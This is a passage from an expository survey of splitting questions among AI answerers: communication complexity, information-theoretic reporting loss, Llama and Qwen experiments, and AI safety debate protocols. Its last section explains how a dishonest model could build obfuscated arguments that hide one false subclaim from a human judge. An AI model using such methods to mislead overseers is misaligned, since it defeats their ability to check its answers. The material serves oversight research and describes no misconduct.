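- The communication budget is the number of steps at which an agent sends a message. It counts messages and not bits, and a message to all the other agents counts once.

Two general results limit what splitting can achieve. First, a single agent can imitate all the others by taking their turns one after another, so splitting a task never reduces its size by more than a constant factor, and depth can't fall below about size divided by w. Second, if a fixed number of messages is enough no matter how finely we divide the input, one agent could do the task alone in a fixed number of steps. Adding agents can therefore make a task substantially faster only if they also send more messages.

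Within these limits, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues find three regimes, each for a different kind of task. The entries below show how each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Task | Communication | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find one fact among N | constant | constant | w |
| State tracking: combine N operations in order | w | N/w + log w | N |
| Chain of k lookups | k | k | at most w × k |

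Recall is the INDEX problem with the query already sent, so every agent has the query and a share of the key-value pairs. A transformer's attention mechanism can compare the query with all the keys in its context in one step. The agent with the matching key then sends the value to the manager. The number of messages stays constant only if the other agents send nothing. In the experiments, each of them reported "NOT_FOUND", so the number of messages grew with the number of agents.

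State tracking covers tasks such as following the pieces in a chess game or working out what a program does to a list. The simplest example is parity, or whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. When N bits are split evenly among w agents, each agent finds the parity of its own piece in about N/w steps. Pairs of agents then combine their results, pairs of pairs combine theirs, and so on for log₂ w levels. With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, this takes roughly 32 + 5 = 37 steps, while a single transformer needs on the order of 1,024.

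This works because the operations are associative, so we can group them in any way that keeps their order. An agent can summarise the middle of the sequence without knowing how it began. For parity, changing any single bit changes the answer, so every agent has to send something, and any protocol needs at least about w messages. The running total of June deliveries splits in the same way.

A chain of lookups is pointer chasing with more parties. Asked for the boss of the friend of George, the agents first look for George's friend. The one that has this fact reports it, and the manager then asks everyone for that person's boss. If the relevant facts alternate between two agents, neither can get more than one step ahead. The agents must exchange on the order of k messages, and extra agents don't shorten the process. (Strictly, the proof leaves room for a small saving in depth, by a factor of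 log(N + k), because one token can hold several bits.)

The lower bound for chains rests on an example that shows how much the agents' communication depends on how we divide the input. Take a list of 1,000 reshufflings of five objects, and ask where the objects end up. If one agent has the first 500 reshufflings and another has the rest, the first agent can combine its half into a single reshuffling. There are only 5! = 120 of these, so seven bits are enough to send it. If one agent instead has the odd-numbered reshufflings and the other the even-numbered ones, each still reads 500, but they must exchange on the order of 1,000 bits to answer the same question.

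### Tests with Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then tried these protocols on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The baseline was majority voting, in which eight copies of a model each received the whole input and the most common answer was the final answer.

To test recall, the paper hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a long collection of essays and had the 8-billion-parameter model look for it. Majority voting got worse as the text grew, while agents reading separate chunks did about equally well at every length. On a simpler test with lists of key-value pairs, splitting gave no clear advantage on short lists, and majority voting sometimes did better. The paper suggests that an agent whose chunk doesn't contain the answer may make one up, so each additional agent adds a small risk of a false answer.

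The parity task used strings of 16 to 512 bits. Combining partial results in a tree consistently beat voting, and by more on longer strings. Using more messages also reduced depth, roughly as the theory predicts. But depth rose slightly again at the highest levels of communication, because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure instead of answering.

The multi-hop questions required 4 to 20 lookups among up to 500 facts, with 20 facts per agent. Asking for one lookup at a time generally worked better than voting, especially on long chains. With only four lookups, voting sometimes did better, probably because each extra round gave the agents another chance to fail. Depth grew with the number of lookups, as expected.

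These tests support the predictions about how time and messages grow, but they are weaker evidence about which tasks an overseer can split. The researchers programmed who would send what to whom and wrote each agent's procedure into the prompts, so the models only had to carry out a split, not find a good one. The researchers also left out reasoning models, partly because these don't reliably follow a prescribed procedure. A stronger single-agent baseline might well have closed some of the gaps.

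### Using the bounds to judge a split

A lower bound is useful mainly because it holds however skilled the answerers are. If two readers may exchange only 500 bits, they can't always tell whether two lists drawn from 1,000 products overlap, even if they are the most capable AI models. By contrast, the limits that researchers find by testing models tend to move when better models appear, as they did for long chains of reasoning and for logic puzzles. An overseer who recognises such a problem can reject the split, allow longer messages or divide the documents differently, without running an experiment.

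A low communication cost offers much less reassurance. Parity requires only one bit from each answerer, yet small mistakes can ruin the result. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculate that if each call to a model goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, a tree of M calls gives the wrong parity with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M) / 2.

A tree that combines 256 bits in groups of four uses 85 calls. With ε = 1%, the final answer is wrong 41% of the time, little better than a coin toss. With ε = 0.1%, it is wrong about 8% of the time. Communication complexity is the same in both cases because it is defined for answerers who make no mistakes with the information they have.

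Communication complexity also ignores how hard the local work is. If agents had unlimited computation, recall and parity would look equally easy. They differ in the table above only because transformers are good at looking things up and slow at tracking changes. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that a model may fail to use a message even when it contains everything the model needs.

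A single answerer with the whole context has similar limits. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a proof, based on communication complexity, that one transformer layer can't reliably apply one function after another once the functions have enough possible inputs. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) analyses pointer chasing within one model's written reasoning, where the straightforward method is again to follow one pointer at a time. So a long chain is slow with or without decomposition, and the amount of communication it requires doesn't by itself determine the decomposition loss.

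A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows the communication complexity of most natural questions. It can be very hard to compute even for a small, fully specified problem. *Communication Complexity is NP-hard* (Hirahara, Ilango and Loff, 2025) proves that, even given a complete table of the right answers for every pair of inputs, finding the exact number of bits is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. *NP-Hardness and Additive Inapproximability of Deterministic Communication Complexity* (Gaspers, He and Mackenzie, 2025) shows that estimating it to within any fixed number of bits is also NP-hard. The table would have about a trillion entries for two inputs of only 20 bits each, and for question (b) it would need an entry for every possible pair of contracts.

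In practice, people have to recognise a known problem inside a new one. For example, checking two contracts for contradictions includes checking two product lists for overlap, so the lower bound for set disjointness applies to the contract check too. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test for groups of language models, uses such known results to grade its tasks. Known problems are easier to recognise in designed tasks than in contracts, and failing to recognise a hard problem in a question is no evidence that the question splits well.

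The bounds also describe the worst case, which may be rare. Suppose two people each make a list from the same 20 products by tossing a coin for each product. The lists have no product in common with probability (3/4)^20, or about 0.3%, so always answering that they overlap is right about 99.7% of the time, without any messages. More generally, Roughgarden notes that about √n log n bits are enough for n products if the two lists are random and independent of each other. For a million products that is around 20,000 bits, far below the worst case.

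In the hard cases, the lists are related. In the standard example, which Razborov proposed in 1992, each list contains a quarter of the items, and the two lists share either one item or none. A firm's contracts may be closer to this than to random lists, because lawyers drafting a new contract usually try to avoid conflicts with the old ones. Any contradictions they miss would be few and hard to find.

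## Information theory: evidence that means something only when combined

Unlike communication complexity, information theory averages over all cases, weighting each by its probability. This can make a measure better reflect the questions an overseer faces, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about something before we find it out. If Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

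H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of entropy is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. When two people each pick from 20 products by tossing a coin for each one, their lists overlap 99.7% of the time, so whether they overlap has an entropy of only about 0.03 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y:

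I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

For example, let Y be whether a firm can meet its June deliveries, Z a production schedule that everyone has, and X a contract that only one answerer has read. Then I(X; Y | Z) is how much someone who has the schedule would learn about Y by reading the contract. These quantities are never negative, because extra evidence can't increase an ideal reasoner's uncertainty on average.

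### Three bits that mean nothing in pairs

Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the results of three fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1. Let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Four of the eight equally likely combinations give Y = 1, so H(Y) is one bit.

Suppose an answerer knows that X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0. Then Y is 1 if X₃ is 0, and 0 if X₃ is 1. Both are still equally likely, so the first two tosses carry no information about Y. The same goes for any other pair and for any single toss. But all three together settle the answer:

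I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 0 and I(X₁, X₂, X₃; Y) = 1 bit.

Synergy is information that pieces of evidence carry only in combination. A question with synergy doesn't necessarily require much communication. Exclusive-or, for example, is the same as parity, which needs only one bit from each answerer. But the answerers' own conclusions are useless, because each can say only that Y is 50% likely to be 1. Splitting the question therefore works only if they pass on their bits rather than their conclusions.

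### Partial information decomposition

Most evidence is a mixture. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing what two sources tell us about an answer into four parts: redundant information that either source provides (Red), information unique to each source (Unq₁ and Unq₂), and synergy (Syn). The parts have to add up as follows:

- I(X₁; Y) = Red + Unq₁
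- I(X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₂
- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

Subtracting the first two lines from the third leaves Syn − Red, known as the redundancy–synergy index. We can calculate it from ordinary mutual information, but it is zero both when the sources don't interact and when equal amounts of redundancy and synergy cancel out. There are three equations and four unknowns, so separating redundancy from synergy requires a definition of one of the four parts. Williams and Beer defined redundancy. For each possible answer, they take the smaller of the amounts of information the sources provide about it, then average these minimums over the answers.

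*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, published two years later in 2012, argued that this definition doesn't fully capture redundancy. The standard counterexample has two independent coin tosses and asks for both results. This question splits perfectly, since each answerer can report one toss and the aggregator can write them side by side. But each toss provides one bit about every possible answer, so the earlier definition gives Red = 1 bit, and the equations then force Syn = 1 bit as well. A measure meant to warn of decomposition loss would therefore flag a question that has none. The paper's own definition gives zero for both.

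Every repair has a price. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can have three properties that ordinary mutual information has:

- No part is negative.
- Information about a two-part answer equals the information about its first part plus the information about its second part once we know the first.
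- Relabelling the possible answers, or merely swapping the order of an answer's two parts, changes nothing.

Partial information decomposition has further problems with three or more sources. Suppose two sources are fair bits, a third is their exclusive-or, and the question asks for all three. The sources carry two bits in total, but *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) recounts a proof that the standard scheme produces three parts of one bit each. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems whose parts all match but whose total information differs. The number of parts also grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four, so nobody could list them for 20 contracts.

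Matthias and colleagues argue that abandoning the programme would be premature. They see principled reasons for giving up either of the first two properties, but consider the third the least negotiable. They also point out that learning rules based on such decompositions already work in neural networks. An overseer doesn't have to settle this debate, because ordinary conditional mutual information is enough to establish when messages can add anything and how much a particular kind of message leaves out.

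### When messages can't add information

Suppose all answerers see a shared context S, U is all the evidence that only some of them hold, and M is the transcript of the messages they exchange. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing groups of agents with single models at equal cost, proves that if U adds no information about Y beyond S, then neither does M. In symbols, if I(Y; U | S) = 0, then I(Y; M | S) = 0.

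The proof uses the general rule that processing evidence can't add information to it. Written out, it takes four steps:

1. The transcript and the separate evidence together tell us at least as much as the transcript alone, so I(Y; M | S) ≤ I(Y; U, M | S).
2. We can count that information in two stages: I(Y; U, M | S) = I(Y; U | S) + I(Y; M | S, U).
3. The first term is zero by assumption. The second is zero because the answerers produce their messages from S and U, plus perhaps some random choices that have nothing to do with Y.
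4. So I(Y; M | S) is at most zero, and it can't be negative.

If every answerer has all 20 contracts, for instance, their discussion can't produce any information the contracts lack, but it may still produce a better answer. The proposition concerns an ideal reader who draws every conclusion the contracts support, and real people and models don't. Discussion gives them more time to work on the same evidence, although a single model could also use that time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi stresses that the proposition doesn't settle which works better.

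The condition also has to hold for all the separate evidence at once. In the three-bit example, an answerer who learns one other answerer's bit gains no information about Y, so someone who tested the answerers in pairs would wrongly conclude that communicating could not help them. Even when the combined evidence is informative, the answerers have to choose the right facts, send them and interpret them correctly.

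### Reporting loss

An aggregator often asks for a judgement instead of evidence, such as how likely it is that a contract conflicts with another one. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen calculate what this costs when every judgement is perfect. Let Y be a yes-or-no answer, and let P* be the list of exact probabilities that the answerers assign to "yes", each based on the shared context and their own evidence. The reporting loss is

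Δ = I(Y; U | S, P*),

which is how much the underlying evidence would still tell someone who already has all the probabilities. Since anyone with S and U could calculate P*, this equals H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U).

Log loss scores a forecast as −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The lowest achievable average log loss is the entropy that remains given what the forecaster knows. The reporting loss is therefore how much higher the average log loss is for the best possible forecasts from the probabilities than for the best possible forecasts from the evidence. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

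Suppose a customer orders one of two types of connector, and a supplier delivers one of the two. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, another knows which type arrived, and the question is whether the delivery matches the order.

- The first agent sees that the customer ordered type A. The delivery is equally likely to be A or B, so the agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match. The report would be the same if the order were for type B.
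- The second agent also reports 50%, whichever type arrived.
- The aggregator receives 50% and 50% in every case, so the uncertainty stays at log 2.
- The two types together settle the question and leave no uncertainty.

The reporting loss is log 2 − 0 = log 2, the largest possible for a yes-or-no question. Better calibrated agents wouldn't help, because both reports are already perfectly calibrated. Further rounds of exchanging probabilities wouldn't help either, because neither agent ever has a reason to move from 50%. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. An aggregator would be wrong to take the agents' agreement as reassurance.

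Sometimes probabilities are all the aggregator needs. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that exchanging beliefs does pool everyone's evidence if the pieces are independent of one another once we know the answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion when each piece of evidence is worth less to someone who already has the others. In the independent case, the aggregator can combine the reports exactly by multiplying the odds and correcting for shared evidence:

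combined odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O_S^(n−1),

where Oᵢ is the odds from answerer i's report and O_S is the odds from the shared evidence alone.

Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. Everyone sees an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and three answerers each see a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, the inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1 that the machine is faulty, and each answerer's odds are 3 × 7/3 = 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Averaging the answerers' probabilities also gives 87.5%. Multiplying their odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%.

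### Tests with language models

Chu and Shen tested these ideas on two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, and on a small Gemma model. They generated every task from known probabilities, so they could calculate the ideal answer.

In their main test of the formula, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. The parity of the code was a further clue, which neither bit revealed alone. They varied the noise to produce nine settings with different reporting losses. They then compared the log loss after using the formula above to combine the agents' probabilities with the log loss when the same model read all the facts. The difference, in nats, is the observed penalty for reporting probabilities.

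| Predicted loss | Observed penalty, 27B | Observed penalty, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.375 |
| 0.275 | 0.290 | 0.244 |
| 0.306 | 0.325 | 0.282 |
| 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.150 |
| 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.338 |
| 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.551 |
| 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For the larger model, the prediction was never off by more than 0.020 nats. The formula is a mathematical identity, so the match is guaranteed if a model reads facts and calculates probabilities without mistakes. The experiment shows that the 27-billion-parameter model came close to doing this on small, fully specified problems.

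The smaller model's penalty was five times the predicted size in one setting and less than half in another, because the model misjudged some probabilities and also made mistakes when it had all the facts. Its column leaves out 19 of 288 predictions because they broke the required format. If those count as failures, reporting probabilities did better than passing on facts in six of the nine settings.

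The compatibility task was closer to ordinary work. One agent knew a customer's requirements for connector type, capacity and temperature, and another knew a product's specifications. For all three models (two Qwen models and Gemma), combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave the right answer in all 60. Always answering "no" would do about as well as combining probabilities, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible. The reported probabilities still carried some information, since their log loss was 0.479 nats, compared with about 0.59 from knowing only how often products are compatible.

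Probability reports lose information because of their format. Other failures came from choosing the wrong facts to send. When the Qwen agents took turns selecting facts for the compatibility task within a 64-token limit, the larger model got 53 of 60 cases right. In all seven errors, the messages lacked a relevant fact, and the model answered the same cases correctly when it had all the facts.

The lookup task was the INDEX problem. With the same 64-token limit, both Qwen models got 100 of 100 lookups right when the agent with the query spoke first, and 74 when the agent with the table had to send as many rows as would fit. Asking first helped only because the rows were wordy. In a compact code, a whole table of up to 64 rows fitted within the limit, and sending it worked as well as asking first. Asking first can also fail. Gemma's agents left out the query in 32 of 50 exchanges and scored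 35 out of 50, compared with 37 for sending rows straight away.

In another test, the larger Qwen model received the query and a full table of 1,024 rows in compact code, and it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When allowed eight times as much reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly. No measure of information would have predicted the three errors, because the model already had all the information it needed.

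### Questions without known probabilities

Reporting loss predicts well when someone knows how likely each combination of evidence and answer is. For the connectors, this means knowing four equal probabilities. For the 20 contracts, it would mean knowing the probability of every set of contracts the firm might plausibly have signed, and the right answer for each set.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that a simpler measure, how much of their own evidence each answerer passes on, isn't enough because it ignores how the pieces combine. Suppose two providers each have one free appointment slot out of 100, numbered 00 to 99, and a coordinator needs to know whether it is the same slot. Two specialists each know a different provider's slot but can send only one digit of it. If both send the first digit and the digits match, ten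 slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten further checks. If one sends the first digit and the other sends the second, only one slot can suit both, and two checks are always enough. Each specialist passes on the same amount of information in both cases.

Researchers have begun to use language models to estimate the missing probabilities. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) took 325 arguments from student essays, each with a claim and two premises, and measured how much the premises helped a model predict the words of the claim. Synergy averaged 0.32 bits per token and redundancy 0.63. But they define redundancy as the smaller of the two premises' separate contributions, and that definition would again find one bit of synergy in the two coin tosses. The redundancy–synergy index doesn't depend on how redundancy is defined, and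 it was positive for only 32% of the arguments.

This kind of synergy also probably has little to do with decomposition. The highest value, 2.61 bits per token, was for the claim that "keeping our pace higher is important". One premise was that a high pace prevents laziness, and the other was that avoiding sluggishness makes success more likely. A reader can judge each premise separately. The measure captures how predictable the wording is, but an overseer wants to know whether the claim is true. The estimates also vary with the language model, so Goodall and colleagues advise against comparing absolute values between models.

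Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, checked such estimates against human data. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 how strongly one piece of text predicts another, for example how much more likely people are to say "push" after hearing "shove" than after hearing other words. With Claude, the best methods ranked pairs of texts in roughly the right order (correlations of 0.58 to 0.78 on three datasets, where 1 is perfect). Much of the error came from misjudging how common each response is overall. Using the true frequencies raised the correlation for word associations from 0.70 to 0.88.

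Asking the same model repeatedly wouldn't fix this. In ten runs on 50 word pairs, Claude's rankings of how often one word follows another had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only about 0.43 with the human data. Newer models may do better, but estimating reporting loss also requires the joint probabilities of the answer and all the answerers' evidence, not just a ranking of pairs. Estimates made one pair at a time can miss synergy.

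Another option is to measure synergy in a system that is already running. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) does this by testing how well two agents' current states jointly predict their future states. This can show whether the agents are coordinating, but only after someone has delegated the task.

Even with the right probabilities, a small average loss can hide a serious failure. Suppose 1% of contract pairs contain a contradiction, and neither contract alone gives any hint of it. Both readers correctly report a 1% chance every time. An aggregator who relies on these reports will miss every contradiction, yet the reporting loss is only 0.056 nats, less than a tenth of the loss in the connector example, because contradictions are rare.

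## Why an answer that splits well can still be hard to check

The measures so far assume that answerers report honestly. But an overseer may also need to supervise a model that misleads, and that model may propose the split as well as the answers. In question (b), one bit per pair of contracts is enough to show whether any two contradict each other, but 190 reports of "no contradiction" prove little if one of the readers has a reason to hide a contradiction. The overseer needs a way to check the reports that takes much less work than rereading the contracts.

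### What debate can decide in principle

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI models argue before a human judge. The models state their answers and take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Suppose a model claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. It has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The model then splits that half in the same way. After 20 halvings only one number is left, so the judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

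Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work (an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. We can write any such problem as a question about a game: is there an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts? An HCH tree could evaluate the same game by giving each possible next statement to another copy.

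An overseer can't tell from this theorem whether a particular question will split well. PSPACE is defined by how the memory needed to answer an infinite family of questions grows with their length. Any single yes-or-no question belongs to it trivially, because a program could store the answer. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows the rules perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only".

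### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half contains the error, but an opponent can't always find out. Barnes and Christiano organised debates between people about physics problems, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

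A simple example uses a large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater still claims that it is, divides the possible factors up to its square root into intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, but finding it amounts to factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large enough numbers.

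This question splits almost perfectly by the measures discussed so far. The intervals don't depend on one another, and each answerer has to report only one bit. But the split fails because the answerers can't work out their bits.

Long arguments have the same weakness even without number theory. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and each is 99% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being right, yet a judge who examines any one step will almost certainly find it sound. For the whole argument to be 95% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable, and few human judges can tell 99% from 99.95%.

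The 37% figure also depends on errors in different steps being independent. If the debaters know that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, each step is still 99% likely to be right, but the argument is certainly wrong. If errors always occur together, the argument is 99% likely to be right. So even perfectly calibrated probabilities for each step aren't enough to determine how likely the whole argument is to be right.

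Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but it isn't clear which. The debater then splits each one the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, only one of which is false.

Honest and dishonest arguments can look the same to a judge. An expert may know the right answer from experience but need a long chain of steps to justify it to a layperson. A dishonest opponent can then say that one step is probably wrong, without saying which. The honest debater might reply that they would have noticed an error, and a judge might accept this in the factoring example. But for the physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

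They conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. Limiting the debaters' computing power reduces the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose answers have a polynomial-length proof that a judge can check using coin tosses. Amplification faces the same problem when a decomposition includes subquestions that the model can't answer.

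### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the model write out its whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that a judge can then check it with a fixed number of human judgements, however long it is. For question (b), the simplest version would work like this:

1. One model, the prover, writes out all 190 comparisons in enough detail for a person to check each one.
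2. The opponent reads them and names one that it considers wrong.
3. A human checks only that comparison, and the result decides the debate.

The opponent has to do about as much work as the prover. A prover could hide a factor only by writing out a check of every possible factor, which would take far too long.

People don't always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. At each step, the prover gives the probability that a human would say yes, and the two models jointly draw a random number to decide which answer to continue with. The opponent can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then polls people about that step. In the paper's example, a prover reviewing research on caffeine and learning estimates that 75% of raters would find a study flawed. If the opponent stops the debate there, the prover wins as long as the share of raters who find the study flawed is close enough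 to 75%.

This version works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to individual judgements. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K. If each probability that a human says yes changes by at most δ, the probability that the final answer is yes changes by at most about K × δ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the judge saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. If an argument has 100 steps and all of them must hold, K can be about 100, which makes K² 10,000, and checking every step would take less work. Even for K = 1, the protocol as written needs millions of samples, though that number doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

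Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two competing models because the main theorems about checking a single prover fail when a computation relies on a black box such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since presented single-prover protocols for such computations.

A greater obstacle is that the model may not be able to write out the full argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a version that humans can judge may be far too long to produce, even if the model's own reasoning is short. Debaters then have to split the argument recursively and explore only part of it, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

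### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursive splitting but makes the opponent an estimator. It only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to locate the flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The prover gets a small payment if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
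2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out what it implies for the question. The prover gains the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability if it named the right direction, and loses the difference if it named the wrong one.
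5. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the question.
6. At the bottom, a human judges the remaining claim, and the same rule applies to the human's verdict.

Suppose the prover claims that a program with four modules works, when exactly one module has a bug and neither model can identify which. The estimator gives the program no chance of working and each module a 75% chance of being sound, with exactly one module faulty. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing on average from step 4. If it picks a module and claims that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 when the module is sound and loses 0.75 when it isn't, for an average gain of 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. The estimator therefore defeats the obfuscated argument without finding the bug.

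If all four modules are sound and the prover knows it, the same estimates cost the estimator 0.25 whichever module the prover picks.

### Stability

The estimator can also use small doubts against an honest prover. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all correct, and its conclusion depends on every one. The estimator can assign each step a 99% chance of being correct but claim that exactly one is wrong, which would make the conclusion certainly false. The honest prover can then show only that the estimate for any given step is off by one percentage point.

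To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the split to be stable. Let z be the list of true answers to the subclaims, and M the rule that combines them. Consider any way of assigning probabilities to lists of answers z′ in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such assignment,

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε.

This has to hold at every point the debate might reach. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

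An equivalent reading is that 1/ρ is the smallest doubt about each subclaim that can completely overturn the answer. For 100 subclaims, the smallest possible values of ρ are:

| Rule for combining the answers | Subclaims that are true | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 100 | 100 |
| The number of true subclaims must be even | Any number | 100 |
| A majority must be true | 67 | about 4 |
| A majority must be true | 100 | 2 |
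| One is enough | 100 | 1 |

Each answerer needs to report at most one bit in all five cases, so stability measures something that message length doesn't. The third row resembles the paper's example, in which two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. About a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

Every split of a question into q subclaims is ρ-stable for ρ = q, because the combined answer can be wrong only if at least one subanswer is wrong. Stability is therefore a matter of degree. With d levels of splitting, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal, whereas picking subclaims at random would need about q^d. If each claim is a majority vote among five subclaims, four of which are true, then ρ is 2, and six levels need about 64 debates instead of 15,625, ignoring constant factors.

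When every subclaim must be true, ρ equals q and splitting saves nothing. Repeatedly halving the 100 steps doesn't help either. Each split has ρ = 2, but reaching single steps takes seven levels, and 2^7 = 128 is more than the original 100 steps.

If the split is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. A prover that gives the right answer for only a fraction a of questions can be limited to a/ρ^(d+1) plus a small margin. This limit doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable split may cause the overseer to reject a correct answer, but it doesn't let a dishonest prover earn more than the limit.

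Both guarantees hold only on average, so an individual debate can still end in the wrong verdict. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by constructing one from the right answers. Nobody has those in practice, so training would have to find an estimator some other way.

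### Can an overseer measure stability in advance?

The protocol's rewards depend on ρ, so the overseer has to choose ρ before the debate begins. An honest prover may lose if ρ is too low, and the rewards for being right become tiny if it is too high.

ρ is easy to calculate for a small split with known answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it equals a standard quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which a computer can find by linear programming. With ten subclaims, someone could run the combining rule on all 1,024 possible sets of answers and record which changes alter the result.

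Calculating ρ requires the true answers to the subclaims, which the overseer usually doesn't have. If 67 of 100 studies support a drug, ρ is about 4, but if only 51 do, ρ is 51 because overturning any one of them removes the majority. The overseer could estimate the likely answers or assume the worst case, which for a majority vote is always a near tie. ρ also depends on how the question is split. One split with a low ρ is enough, so a high ρ for another doesn't prove that the question is unsuitable.

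The type of question gives a rough indication of whether an argument will be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stable arguments where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science, and unstable ones in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. Arguments about contracts may often be unstable too. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

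Experiments have so far shown little about stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Training failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through reinforcement learning. However, the models were small, the trees were shallow, and the estimator was often uncertain even when given the whole passage. Guan and Hou assessed stability only by whether the subclaims were coherent, and didn't test obfuscated arguments.

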